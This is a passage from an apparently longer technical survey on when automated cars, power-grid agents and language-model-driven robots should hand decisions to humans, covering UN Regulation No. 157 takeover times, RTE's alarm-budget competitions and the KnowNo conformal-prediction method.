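When a collision is imminent, there is no time for a handover, so the regulation requires the car to brake as hard as necessary or swerve where appropriate without waiting for the driver, as Bainbridge's advice would suggest. The regulation also permits the car to suppress the driver's input if it detects that her action is about to cause a collision, an override that Li and colleagues would consider unsafe.

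The original regulation, which the United Nations lists as in force since January 2021, limited these systems to 60 km/h. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h, but only for cars that can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations, Britain and Germany proposed another change in September 2026 to how manufacturers keep their safety management in line with the rules.

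Broader rules should soon join No. 157. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems, with support from the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and Britain. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (2026) reports that officials expect them to enter into force in January 2027. The forum adopted the same requirements under two international agreements. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) lists the version under the older agreement as No. 185 and records late changes to its fallback requirements. A United Nations notice (2026) explains that No. 185 will apply to every party that has not objected or opted out.

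Drivers will probably keep a role under these rules. A British proposal from April 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, describes systems that may pass control to a "fallback user" when an official directing traffic gives instructions. It also allows remote intervention, which suits cars with nobody at the wheel. China is preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the standards will strengthen requirements for training users.

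### How long drivers take

Driving researchers call the driver's response a "takeover" even when the car starts the transfer. Wiehr and colleagues summarise Eriksson and Stanton's review of 25 studies of urgent takeovers. The studies allowed drivers an average of 6.37 seconds, and drivers reacted in an average of 2.96 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.96 seconds. The ten seconds in the regulation are more than three times the average reaction time.

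The comparison is less reassuring because drivers react faster when a situation is urgent. In Eriksson and Stanton's own experiment on non-urgent handovers, drivers took longer. A meta-analysis of 129 studies found the same effect of urgency, and that drivers took longer on average when they were using a tablet or similar device. Regulation No. 157 partly addresses this distraction by requiring the car's own displays to stop showing films or games as soon as the car issues a transition demand, but the car can't stop a driver from reading a book.

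Reacting is also only the first part of taking over. The research that Wiehr and colleagues used to choose their 15-second interval gives later times for the other parts, and a separate study by Merat and colleagues measured how long drivers took to regain stable control:

| What happens | Time after the request |
|---|---|
| The driver first reacts, in urgent studies | About 3 seconds on average |
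| Her hands and feet are in place and she has confirmed that she is taking over | 7–8 seconds |
| The car may begin a minimum risk manoeuvre | 10 seconds or more |
| She has glanced at the mirrors and instruments | 12–15 seconds |
| She has stable control of the car | About 40 seconds |

These times come from different experiments, so they only roughly describe what one driver would do. But they suggest that ten seconds is enough for most drivers to take the wheel, and probably too short for many to work out what is happening around them. At 130 km/h, the car would travel about 1.4 kilometres in the 40 seconds that drivers needed to regain stable control.

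The regulation sets a minimum time that the car must wait for the driver to respond, but no minimum before she can take control. During a transition demand, the system switches off once she takes hold of the wheel and it confirms that she is attentive. She counts as attentive if she is looking mainly at the road ahead or at the rear-view mirrors. A driver who grabs the wheel after three seconds may therefore be in control before she has checked the next lane. In an experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers given five seconds to take over decided faster than those given seven, but took over less well.

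The rules therefore protect a driver who is slow to take over better than one who takes over hastily. They allow the car to ease the change by gradually reducing its steering support after the handover.

### Asking someone who has stopped watching

The car alerts the driver because she may understand a scene that it can't interpret, but she has been looking at something else while the scene developed. What she missed matters more for some decisions than for others. She can probably see what to do as soon as she looks up if a police officer is waving cars onto the hard shoulder, but if a car ahead has been swerving for the last half minute, she needs to know what it did before she looked up.

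In the second case, the car has information that the driver needs. In one of the spoken explanations in Wiehr and colleagues' simulator study, the driver heard that a red car ahead had changed lanes three times in the last ten seconds, and that its driver might be ill or drunk. The car has time for only a sentence or two before the driver has to act, so it can't pass on everything it has observed, which is what Garber and colleagues' result would require. Its designers have to choose what the driver most needs to hear.

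Availability checks do little to solve this problem. A driver who blinks and moves her head while watching a film counts as available under Regulation No. 157, because the regulation is meant to let her do other things while the car drives. Some transition demands also serve to check that the car still has an operator, rather than to request her judgement. The car issues one when she unbuckles her belt or stops responding, even though it may still be able to drive, and it stops if it has no operator.

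Designers should also compare the driver with the car's fallback, because a car that keeps control can stop instead of driving on. Stopping in a fast lane may be so dangerous that handing over to even a poorly prepared driver is the better choice. If the car can stop on an empty hard shoulder, it should call the driver only if she is much better prepared than that. The 2023 amendments require faster cars to be able to change lanes before they stop. This makes the fallback safer at high speed and weakens the case for a rushed handover.

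Another approach is to keep the driver's attention from drifting too far. *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (2021) describes software that computes when a car should alert the driver to keep her attentive, but the planned simulator trial had not yet been run. Such alerts make a self-driving car less useful, since a driver who has to keep checking the road can't do much else.

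An early warning that leaves the car in control is a less demanding compromise. Wiehr and colleagues cite a study in which people who heard an alert before the handover looked at the road more and stopped their other task sooner. In another study they cite, people who received early explanations of a suitable manoeuvre responded faster and had more time left before a collision.

A needless warning only makes the driver glance up once or twice, so the car can give one on weaker evidence than it would need for a handover. In the invented road example, it could warn her on C's first move and hand over on the second. Of every eight warnings, two would lead to a handover, and one of those two would precede a failure. She would have three steps to look up and understand the traffic, and she would not have to take the wheel after the other six warnings.

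## Power-grid agents that raise alarms to control-room operators

Trouble on an electricity grid can build slowly enough that a planner that recognises it early could give its operator half an hour or more, whereas the driver of an automated car may have only seconds to understand a situation and act. RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, has tested whether software agents can give such early warnings. In its Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, which began in 2019, agents operate a simulated grid. The 2021 competition also scored them on whether they warned a human operator before they failed.

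### Keeping power lines below their limits

Grid operators can't send electricity from a particular power station to a particular town, because power divides among the available lines according to the laws of physics (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*). Each line can carry only so much before it overheats and sags dangerously close to the ground. If an overloaded line disconnects, its power moves to other lines and may overload them too. This can start a cascading failure, in which one line after another disconnects until some customers lose their supply.

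Operators have two main ways to relieve an overloaded line: switching and redispatch. Switching changes the routes that power can take. Operators can disconnect or reconnect a whole line, or rearrange the connections inside a substation. A substation has several busbars, which are conductors that join lines, generators and consumers. Moving some of these connections to a second busbar splits the substation into two separate points on the network. Redispatch means having some power stations produce less and others more.

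Switching costs almost nothing, whereas grid companies must compensate producers for redispatch. But there are too many ways to switch for anyone to check them all in time. The grid in the 2021 competition had only 36 substations, yet agents could choose from more than 70,000 switching actions.

### What grid operators know

Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2022) say in *Learning to run a power network with trust* that experienced operators have expertise that existing machine-learning models can't easily capture. They say operators make most real-time decisions from experience, along with rules and manuals, and adapt their rules of thumb to their own network over years of work and simulator training. Bainbridge described similar practised judgement in process plants.

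The claim is plausible but weakly supported. Marot and colleagues cite a general handbook on evaluating human work, not measurements of grid operators. Nobody in the competition tested whether operators could foresee failures that the agents missed, whereas the swap test did check this for emergency doctors.

The planner may also sometimes know more than the operators. Van der Sar and colleagues write that operators often rely on experience because simulating the options is demanding, and that an agent might find cheap remedies they overlook. Grid companies make little use of switching, and rearranging substations is one of the less explored options. Marot and colleagues cite the Texas power cuts of early 2021 as a case where operators struggled with rare events. An agent that hands over control mainly in rare events may do so when operators are also most likely to make mistakes.

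### An alarm budget

By 2021 the competitions had produced agents that ran the simulated grid fairly well but were still far from perfect. Marot (2022) said in a presentation that operators would not trust such an agent to work alone, so the organisers wanted an assistant that could communicate with operators and hand them control. About 100 people took part in the new competition.

Each agent ran the grid for 24 simulated weeks, in five-minute steps. Its inputs included the current flow on every line, but not future demand, future wind and solar output, or which lines would fail. It could also simulate the effect of an action. A separate program, called the opponent, cut one of ten lines about once a day, for two to eight hours. It was more likely to cut heavily loaded lines. A line that stayed overloaded for about 15 minutes disconnected automatically, and the week ended in failure if any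 customers lost power.

At any step, the agent could raise an alarm and name which of three areas of the grid was in trouble. Each alarm used 1 unit of an attention budget, which refilled at 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of 3. An agent with a full budget could therefore raise three alarms in quick succession, but it then had to wait 16 hours to raise another, or two days for the budget to refill completely.

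Marot and colleagues chose 35 minutes as the ideal warning, to give an operator time to study the problem and make an informed decision. An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout. Later alarms left too little time for a study, and they considered earlier ones too unselective. An agent that got through the week scored 100 for its alarms, whether or not it had raised any. One that blacked out without a valid alarm scored −200. If it had raised a valid alarm t minutes before the blackout, it scored

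100 × [1 − ((35 − t)/25)²] × F,

where F was 1 if the alarm named the right area and about 0.67 if it did not. If there were several valid alarms, only the best one counted. The alarm score made up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid determined the other 70%.

The paper's formula does not square the timing term, but the published scores fit only if it is squared. For example, an alarm raised 40 minutes ahead for the wrong area scored 64, which is 100 × (1 − 0.2²) × 0.67. Without the square, it would have scored 54, or 80 if the area had been right. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alarmReward*, which defines a similar reward for training agents, also squares the term.

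The budget is a simple way to discourage an agent from asking about everything. Unlike consulting under the basic cost rule, a needless alarm did not lower the score directly. It mattered only if the agent later needed an alarm and had too little budget left to raise one. The budget stopped growing once it was full, so an agent that expected a quiet day could raise an alarm without penalty, though a real operator would still have had to look into it.

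Every alarm in the competition also reduced the budget by the same amount, whether or not it was useful, and only time restored the budget. Yet Marot and colleagues say that a relevant warning strengthens trust between operator and agent, an irrelevant one weakens it, and a blackout without a warning seriously damages it.

### How the two best agents raised alarms

The winning agent, Xd_silly, and the runner-up, SupremaciaChina, each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 weeks. They failed in seven of the same weeks and one different week each. The winner raised a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts and the runner-up before four. The best-timed alarm before each blackout came as follows:

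| Time before the blackout | Winner's blackouts | Runner-up's blackouts | Score for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes | 0 | 1 | −200 |
| 45 minutes | 1 | 1 | 56 |
| 40 minutes | 1 | 1 | 64 |
| 35 minutes, right area | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 35 minutes, wrong area | 1 | 0 | 66.7 |
| 20 minutes | 1 | 1 | 42.7 |
| 15 minutes | 0 | 1 | 24 |
| 10 minutes | 3 | 3 | −200 |

The agents raised an alarm before each of the seven blackouts for which they scored −200. One alarm came too early, and the other six came exactly ten minutes ahead, just too late to count. Many of the late alarms followed the sudden loss of a high-voltage line, after which the agent could not keep the grid running for long.

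The scores also imply that only one of the nine valid alarms named the right area. Picking one of the three areas at random would have been right three times on average. With so few alarms, the result could easily be bad luck, but it gives no evidence that the agents could locate the trouble. An operator who trusted the named area would usually have started her study in the wrong place.

The winner's alarms were timed much better than chance. The winner raised about 0.63 alarms a day, and each was a valid warning only for blackouts that began 15 to 55 minutes later. At that rate, randomly timed alarms would have given valid warning of about 2% of blackouts.

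When a line became overloaded, the winning agent searched for a sequence of up to four actions that would relieve the overload. A neural network estimated how each action would affect the lines, and the agent then simulated the most promising sequences. It raised an alarm only if it found no solution, and never within three steps of its last alarm.

The runner-up simulated actions from a prepared list and chose the best one for the current step, without planning ahead. Its main alarm rule checked whether any lines were overloaded or disconnected, and left at least five steps between alarms. The agent also had a learned model that estimated how appropriate an alarm would be, and could raise one when the estimate passed 70%. In validation tests, adding this model to the rule improved the alarm score by a few points.

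In one January week, the runner-up used up its alarm budget on the third day, raising its last alarm 75 minutes before its blackout. It then made a long series of changes that took the grid far from its usual layout, and it could not raise another alarm. The winner got through the same evening with four actions. It failed 95 minutes before the end of the week, but it had saved enough of its budget to raise a valid alarm 20 minutes before it failed.

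Some of the good timing was luck, however. In two other weeks, both agents raised their last alarm 35 to 45 minutes before the blackout and then ran out of budget. Marot and colleagues think the agents would probably have raised another alarm if they had had budget left.

Alarms also accounted for most of the winner's lead. An earlier version of the paper (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) gives the winner a total of 57.45 and the runner-up 47.63. About 6.2 points of the 9.8-point difference came from alarms and 3.6 from running the grid. These totals imply slightly lower alarm scores than the week-by-week results do, so the two sets of figures may come from different runs.

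### Why better agents are harder to write alarms for

Marot and colleagues also tested two simple alarm rules on two other agents. One did nothing, and the other simulated many possible actions and chose among them. Both eventually failed in all 24 month-long scenarios, so a perfect rule would have given 24 valid warnings for each agent.

The first rule raised an alarm whenever a line was out of service and another was overloaded. The second added a forecast. It simulated the loss of each line that the opponent might cut, and raised an alarm if this would cause a large enough overload and there had been no recent alarm. The number of blackouts with a valid alarm was as follows:

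| Agent | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 14 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Simulates and acts | 10 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

The better rule added seven valid warnings for the agent that did nothing, but only three for the more capable one. When the first agent faces a missing line and an overload, failure is almost inevitable, so a rule that detects trouble on the grid also predicts that agent's failure. A capable agent often fixes the same problem, so the rule uses up the budget on trouble the agent can handle and has none left when the agent gets stuck. The failures that remain also have more complicated causes, which a simple rule is less likely to detect.

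A condition for handing control to operators therefore has to predict where this planner will fail, and designers need to revise it when the planner improves. Marot and colleagues conclude that rules are not enough and that agents may have to learn when to raise alarms. The winner's method suggests that designers could instead base the alarm on the planner's failure to find a solution. The planner would then automatically raise fewer alarms as it got better at finding solutions.

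The share of blackouts preceded by a warning is also a poor way to compare agents. The agent that did nothing had the highest share, 21 of 24, because its failures were predictable. An operator would much rather have the winning agent, which usually avoided blackouts, although it warned of only five in eight of those that occurred.

### How much the alarms would be worth

No human operators took part in the competition, so nobody answered when an agent raised an alarm. The agent's fallback was to keep control until the week ended or the grid failed. In the terms used for other planners, the alarm was closer to an early warning than to a handover.

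If a blackout occurred, a perfectly timed alarm for the right area earned 100 points, the same alarm score as preventing the blackout. In effect, the scoring assumed that an operator with 35 minutes' notice would always save the grid and that one with ten minutes' notice would be no help. Marot and colleagues acknowledge that later competitions might adjust the 35 minutes, but they did not measure how an operator's chance of success changes with the time available.

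The sharp cutoff at ten minutes could give very different scores to alarms raised at the same time. In one February week, both agents raised an alarm at the same moment. The winner's grid failed ten minutes later and the runner-up's 15 minutes later, so the winner scored −200 and the runner-up 24. The runner-up's grid lasted longer because of how the agent ran it after the alarm.

Leaving people out made needless alarms easier to count, because the agent always carried on after an alarm. The winner's 24 runs lasted about 132 days, so at 0.63 alarms a day it must have raised roughly 80. Even if it had used its full budget of three alarms just before each of its eight blackouts, that would account for only 24. So at least two-thirds of its alarms were not soon followed by a blackout.

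The alarms could still be worthwhile, even with that many needless ones. If an operator spent half an hour on each of the 80, they would take about 40 hours over 19 weeks, or roughly two hours a week, and she would have had useful notice of five blackouts. A blackout is far worse than the time spent on 16 half-hour studies, so the alarms would be worthwhile even if she could prevent only a small share of the blackouts. They would be worthless only if she could do nothing the agent had not already tried. We can't tell from the competition which is true.

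An experiment could test whether alarms give operators enough time to prevent blackouts. Researchers could pause the simulated grid at the alarm, give control to a trained operator, and later rerun the same week without her. The opponent's attacks would have to be the same in both runs. Researchers could also vary the amount of notice and measure how often she prevents the blackout.

An experiment with operators on a simulated grid would miss part of what they know. The agent sees the complete state of the simulated grid, so operators have no missing facts to add. On a real grid, an operator might know something the agent doesn't, such as when a repair crew phones to say that a line will be back in service within the hour. The simulation would mostly test operators' judgement, on a network they had not spent years learning.

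The attention budget rests on a similar assumption, because the organisers chose the number without measuring how many alarms an operator can handle. It also covers only one agent, although an operator may get requests from other systems at the same time. Marot and colleagues had good reason to include a limit, since too many alarms would annoy operators and too few would leave them uninformed. Whether 1.5 alarms a day is right depends on how long each study takes and what else the operator has to do.

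### Predicting an agent's failures

In a larger study, *Fault Detection for Agents on Power Grid Topology Optimization*, Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) tried to learn the signs that an agent is about to fail. They ran three agents through 1,662 simulated weeks on the full 118-substation grid, ten times each. One agent did nothing, and the other two rearranged substations when lines came close to their limits. The agent that did nothing failed in 99% of its runs, and the other two in about 70%. The three agents failed 39,635 times in total.

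Lehna and colleagues sorted the failures into five groups by the state of the grid just beforehand, and the most common group depended on the agent. When the agent did nothing, 56% of failures fell into a group with many disconnected and badly overloaded lines. For the two active agents, about 60% fell into a group where many substations had changed from their original layout. This supports Marot and colleagues' explanation of why one alarm rule worked better for a passive agent. It does not prove that the changes caused the failures, since active agents change more substations whether or not they fail.

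The researchers then trained several models to predict from the state of the grid whether the agent would survive or was 25, 15 or 5 minutes from failure. The best model combined many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. It classified cases correctly among these four outcomes 82% of the time. It distinguished survival from failure 87% of the time, and did equally well at this on data from a separate test environment.

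The model did worst 25 minutes before a failure, when an operator would most want its help. It leaned towards "survives" in 38% of cases at that point. The grid often looks normal then, because the line whose loss will cause the failure is still working. The model was much more certain five minutes ahead, but an alarm raised that late would not count under the 2021 rules.

An accuracy of 87% could also mean many needless alarms. Half of the examples in the study came shortly before a failure, a much higher share than a real grid would have. Suppose that failure is near in only 10 of every 1,000 tense moments, and that the model is 87% accurate for both failures and survivals. It would detect about 9 of the failures and raise about 129 false alarms. Designers could raise the threshold for an alarm, but the model would then miss more failures.

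About a tenth of failures had the same cause. The opponent often cut a line between two particular substations, and nearby lines then overloaded and failed in less than 15 minutes. The agents could not prevent this because they had no action for cutting off some customers to reduce demand. Lehna and colleagues describe this omission as a design error and suggest adding the action. If real operators could cut off customers, handing control to them would help even if they knew nothing the agent didn't.

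### Warning before a line fails

Many alarms in 2021 were late because a blackout could follow the loss of a line within minutes, and no agent could predict which line the opponent would cut next. The 2023 competition, which RTE organised with the Île-de-France region, removed the need to predict when a line would fail. For each line the opponent might cut, the agent could send an alert in advance if it expected to be unable to cope with that line's loss.

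This is close to how grid companies already work. Van der Sar and colleagues note that these companies usually follow the N-1 standard, which requires the grid to stay secure after any single component fails. An alert identifies a line for which the agent can't meet that standard. The line is still working at that point, so the operator may have time to prepare.

The new rules also penalised needless alerts directly. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* gives these default values for training agents, which the reward applies once for each attack on a line:

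| What happens in the hour after the attack | Agent had sent an alert | Agent had not sent an alert |
|---|---|---|
| The grid survives | −1 | +1 |
| The grid blacks out | +2 | −10 |

Let p be the chance of a blackout if the line fails. With these values, an alert is worth 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average, and silence is worth −10p + (1 − p) = 1 − 11p. The alert is better when p is above 1/7, or about 14%. At p = 0.10, an alert is worth −0.7 and silence −0.1, so the agent should stay silent. At p = 0.20, an alert is worth −0.4 and silence −1.2, so it should send one.

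To use this threshold well, an agent needs a good estimate of p for each line. An example agent from RTE (2023) uses a simpler method, simulating the loss of each line and sending alerts for those that would cause the worst overloads. Like the 2021 alarm rules, this method measures trouble on the grid but not whether the agent could fix it.

The French software company Artelys reports that its agent finished first, in Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024). Its scores and those of the next two teams were as follows:

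| Team | Running the grid | Use of renewables | Alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 61.52 | 85.10 | 61.13 | 64.96 |
| Second | 61.93 | 98.10 | 48.97 | 64.11 |
| Third | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 | 60.82 |

The scoring code published by RTE (2023) weights grid operation at 60%, alerts at 25% and renewables at 15%. With these weights, Artelys scored about 2.2 points lower than the second-placed team on grid operation and renewables combined, but 3.0 points higher on alerts, so it won because it was better at recognising its own likely failures. Van der Sar and colleagues list a different winner for 2023, but that was for a contest that repeated the 2022 task.

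A second test in the same competition ran the agents on a more realistic simulator that they had not seen before. The Artelys agent's score fell from 66.24 to 61.74, then rose to 63.29 after some retraining. The score did not include alerts, so the test did not show whether the agent could detect that it had become less reliable. If an agent uses simulation to decide when to ask for help, an inaccurate simulator could lead it to choose a bad action and also predict that the action will work.

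### From competitions to control rooms

Artelys thinks interface design is probably the most important problem to solve before operators can use these agents. Operators make the final decision, so an agent has to help them understand and justify it. Artelys and the Dutch grid company TenneT are developing a tool that proposes substation layouts a day ahead. Operators would then have hours to compare a proposal with what they know about the network. This could make better use of their judgement than an alarm 35 minutes before a blackout.

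Other researchers are still trying to reduce the need for alarms. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, tested agents that search through sequences of actions before choosing one. Their best agent kept a small 14-substation grid operating for an average of 98.43% of a four-week run, compared with 10.5% for an agent that did nothing. That grid has only 203 distinct switching actions, so the search is far easier than on the 2021 grid.

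This kind of search can also help an agent decide when to call an operator. If an agent examines many possible futures and most end in a blackout, it has a reason to raise an alarm before any line is overloaded. The team that came third in 2021 used a similar method, and van der Sar and colleagues explain that its alarms used the same look-ahead. Its alarm score was still slightly below the runner-up's, so looking further ahead did not by itself produce better warnings.

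## Robots that ask for help at a chosen error rate

The organisers of the 2021 grid competition fixed how many alarms an agent could raise, then counted the blackouts it failed to warn about. A designer can instead choose how often a planner may fail, then work out when it has to ask for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) does this for robots that take instructions in everyday language, using a method called KnowNo, from "know when you don't know".

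Suppose a user tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The robot's planner is a large language model that receives the instruction and a text description of the scene. If the robot microwaves the metal bowl, it could damage the microwave or start a fire. The user knows which bowl she means, so the robot could find out by asking. But language models are often confident when they are wrong, so the robot can't rely on the model's stated confidence to decide when to ask.

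KnowNo first has the model list four different next steps. It adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles all five and asks the model for the letter of the correct one. A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, so the probabilities of the five letters show how confident the model is in each option. The probability of a whole sentence is a worse measure of confidence because it also depends on the sentence's length. When Ren and colleagues tested sentence probabilities on instructions with vague numbers, such as "a few blocks", the robot asked for help every time, compared with 79% of the time with letter probabilities.

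### Setting the threshold

To decide which options are plausible, KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's unreliable confidence into a set of answers with a known error rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the procedure, which works as follows for a robot:

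1. Collect N calibration tasks of the kind the robot will face, and record the right answer to each.
2. Find the probability f that the model gave to each right answer, and calculate the score s = 1 − f. A high score means that the model thought the right answer unlikely.
3. Choose the permitted error rate, ε. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call this score ŝ.
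4. In each new task, keep every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − ŝ.

If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the user.

Suppose that in ten calibration tasks the model assigned the right answers probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.55, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10. The scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90. With a permitted error rate of 20%, k is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, rounded up to 9. The ninth score is 0.70, so the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.30.

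Now the user asks for the bowl. The model gives 0.48 to microwaving the plastic bowl, 0.35 to microwaving the metal one, 0.12 to putting the plastic bowl on top of the microwave, 0.03 to doing that with the metal bowl, and 0.02 to an option not listed. What the robot does depends on the permitted error rate:

| Permitted error rate | k | Lowest probability kept | Options kept | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
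| 30% | 8 | 0.40 | 1 | Microwaves the plastic bowl |
| 20% | 9 | 0.30 | 2 | Asks which bowl |
| 10% | 10 | 0.10 | 3 | Asks |
| 5% | 11 | None | 5 | Asks |

The last row requires an eleventh score, but the ten calibration tasks provide only ten, so the robot has to keep every option. Ten tasks are too few for any error rate below 1 in 11.

The method works because the new task comes from the same source as the calibration tasks, so its score is equally likely to fall at any position in a ranking of all eleven. It has a 9 in 11 chance, or about 82%, of being among the lowest nine, in which case the right option passes the threshold. This holds even if the model is poor. A poor model gives low probabilities to right answers, which lowers the threshold, so the robot keeps more options and asks for help more often.

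### What the guarantee covers

Ren and colleagues prove that a robot using KnowNo will complete, on average, at least 1 − ε of its tasks if the tasks resemble the calibration tasks, the user always picks the right option when the robot offers it, and the robot can carry out the chosen option.

A small calibration set can, by chance, produce a threshold that allows far more errors than intended. With ten tasks and a permitted error rate of 20%, about one calibration set in 20 would produce a threshold that keeps the right option in fewer than 60% of new tasks. KnowNo therefore uses 400 tasks and a stricter threshold, so that the designer can be 99% sure of meeting the target. To be that sure of staying within a 15% error rate, she has to calibrate for about 11%. Ren and colleagues took about an hour and a half to label 400 tasks for single steps and four hours for plans of several steps.

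Even with perfect calibration, the guarantee holds only on average across tasks. Suppose nine in ten of a robot's tasks involve drawers and one in ten involves the microwave. If it always gets the drawers right and the microwave wrong, it meets a 90% target. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the score KnowNo uses tends to miss too often on hard groups of cases and too rarely on easy ones. A designer can calibrate separately for groups she identifies in advance, but no method can guarantee the same rate in every situation without further assumptions.

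In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a user told the robot to put the soda in the drawer, without specifying which of two drawers she meant. Only the top drawer passed the threshold, so the robot used it without asking. She meant the top drawer, so the task counted as a success. But Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the model's bias towards top drawers, and the robot would have made the same choice if she had wanted the middle one.

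The guarantee also lapses when conditions change. If the robot moves to a household where people give vaguer instructions, its old threshold may be too high, which would make it ask too rarely until someone collects new calibration tasks.

### Plans with several steps

A robot that is right 90% of the time at each of five independent steps will complete the whole plan only 59% of the time, so calibrating each step separately is not enough to keep the whole plan within the chosen error rate. Separate calibration would also break the assumption that new cases resemble the calibration cases, because each action changes what the robot faces next.

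KnowNo instead treats a whole task as one calibration case and scores it by the lowest probability the model gave to a right action at any step. If those probabilities were 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the task's score is 0.4. The designer sets the threshold from these scores, and the robot applies it at every step. If the least likely right action meets the threshold, all the others do too, so the robot keeps the right action among its options throughout the plan in at least 1 − ε of tasks. As long as this happens, the user's answers keep the robot on the correct path, and each new step resembles those in the calibration tasks.

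A longer plan is more likely to include a step where the model gives the right action low confidence, so the threshold falls. More wrong options then pass at every step, and the robot asks for help more often.

### Tests in simulation and on real robots

Ren and colleagues tested each method on a simulated robot arm that moved coloured blocks and bowls, with a permitted error rate of 15%. They ran each method 200 times on each of three types of ambiguity. KnowNo's error rate was the closest to the target overall. KnowNo asked for help on 18% of tasks when the instruction used an unusual name for an object, 79% when it was vague about numbers and 69% when it was vague about position.

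KnowNo's closest competitor was a simple rule that adds options, starting with the most likely, until their total probability passes a chosen level. For the same success rate, KnowNo needed up to 24% less help than this rule on the most ambiguous tasks. Asking the model whether it was certain also worked well at some success levels, but gave the designer no way to choose the error rate.

They then tried two real robots. One sorted toy food onto two plates according to a simulated person's tastes, which the model knew only in part, with a permitted error rate of 25%. The other fetched, stored and threw away items in an office kitchen, with a permitted rate of 15%. Ren and colleagues tuned the simple rule to produce as many correct plans as KnowNo, so that the two differed mainly in how often they asked:

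| Robot and method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Food sorting, simple rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Food sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | None |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, simple rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | None |

KnowNo lowered the rate of requests for help by 14 percentage points in both settings, but neither robot was close to working alone. The food-sorting robot asked for help at least once in 92% of its 50 trials. Many of the instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so a robot in an ordinary kitchen might ask less often.

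The kitchen robot also failed at tasks it had planned correctly, because its movements succeeded only about 86% of the time. The guarantee covers only the choice of action, so a user who asked for 85% success got 76%.

The plan figures also don't show how reliable the robot is when it doesn't ask for help. Out of every 100 kitchen tasks, it acted alone on about 33, and it had a wrong plan in 13 of the 100. If all 13 wrong plans were among the 33, the robot would have been wrong 39% of the time when acting alone. The true figure is probably lower, since some failures occur when the robot asks but doesn't offer the right option. A designer who cares about missed handovers should separately measure how often the robot is wrong when it acts alone.

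KnowNo compensates for a language model's poor confidence scores by asking for help more often. When GPT-3.5 replaced the original model, it was strongly biased towards the answer options D and E. The robot's plans were still correct 87% of the time, but it had to ask for help on 86% of tasks.

### Whether newer models know when to ask

The models in these experiments date from 2023. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) tested KnowNo with other models, including GPT-4 and the newer Llama 3, on a harder set of 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions. The instructions in each pair were nearly identical, but only one was ambiguous. For example, in a kitchen with a ceramic mug and a glass one, one instruction might ask for coffee in the ceramic mug and the other for coffee in a mug. The robot should ask about a preference like this, but not about common sense, such as whether to wash vegetables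 for a salad.

With KnowNo and two related methods, the robot usually either always asked for help or never did, and it treated clear and ambiguous versions of an instruction much alike. Having the model label its answer "certain" or "uncertain" gave more accurate predictions in most cases. When Ivanova and colleagues reran KnowNo with GPT-3.5 on its original kitchen tasks, which had one step and only three or four objects, their results were consistent with the 2023 paper. The harder instructions therefore probably explain much of the difference.

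This is consistent with the guarantee, which limits how often the robot fails but does not ensure that it asks about the right things. If a model's confidence is unrelated to ambiguity, a robot can meet its target by making many needless handovers.

More recent models still have this problem. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) studied models that placed puzzle pieces by following a helper's instructions. GPT-5 asked for clarification far more often than GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.5. All three asked more when their reported beliefs were spread over more possibilities, but those beliefs predicted the models' mistakes too weakly to be a reliable basis for deciding when to ask.

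Researchers have therefore tried to improve the confidence scores before calibrating them. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) had the model reason about the uncertainty in a task first, and reported fewer unnecessary questions. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) penalized the model during training when a wrong option passed the threshold along with the right one. In the earlier example, if the plastic bowl is right, the penalty is 0.05, the amount by which the metal bowl's score exceeds the 0.30 threshold. This reduced requests for help in the paper's tests, but training cannot reveal which bowl a user means if neither her words nor the scene indicates it.

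Other work relaxes the assumptions behind the guarantee. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) deals with models that turn images and instructions directly into movements. The method sets the threshold for requesting an expert by running complete tasks, so a fumbled grasp counts as a failure just as a bad plan does.

KnowNo also assumes that users answer its questions correctly. If users of the kitchen robot answered 5% of its questions wrongly, wrong plans could rise from 13% to about 16%, above the permitted 15%. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) criticises KnowNo for this assumption and tries to design questions that people find easier to answer.

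### When the stakes differ

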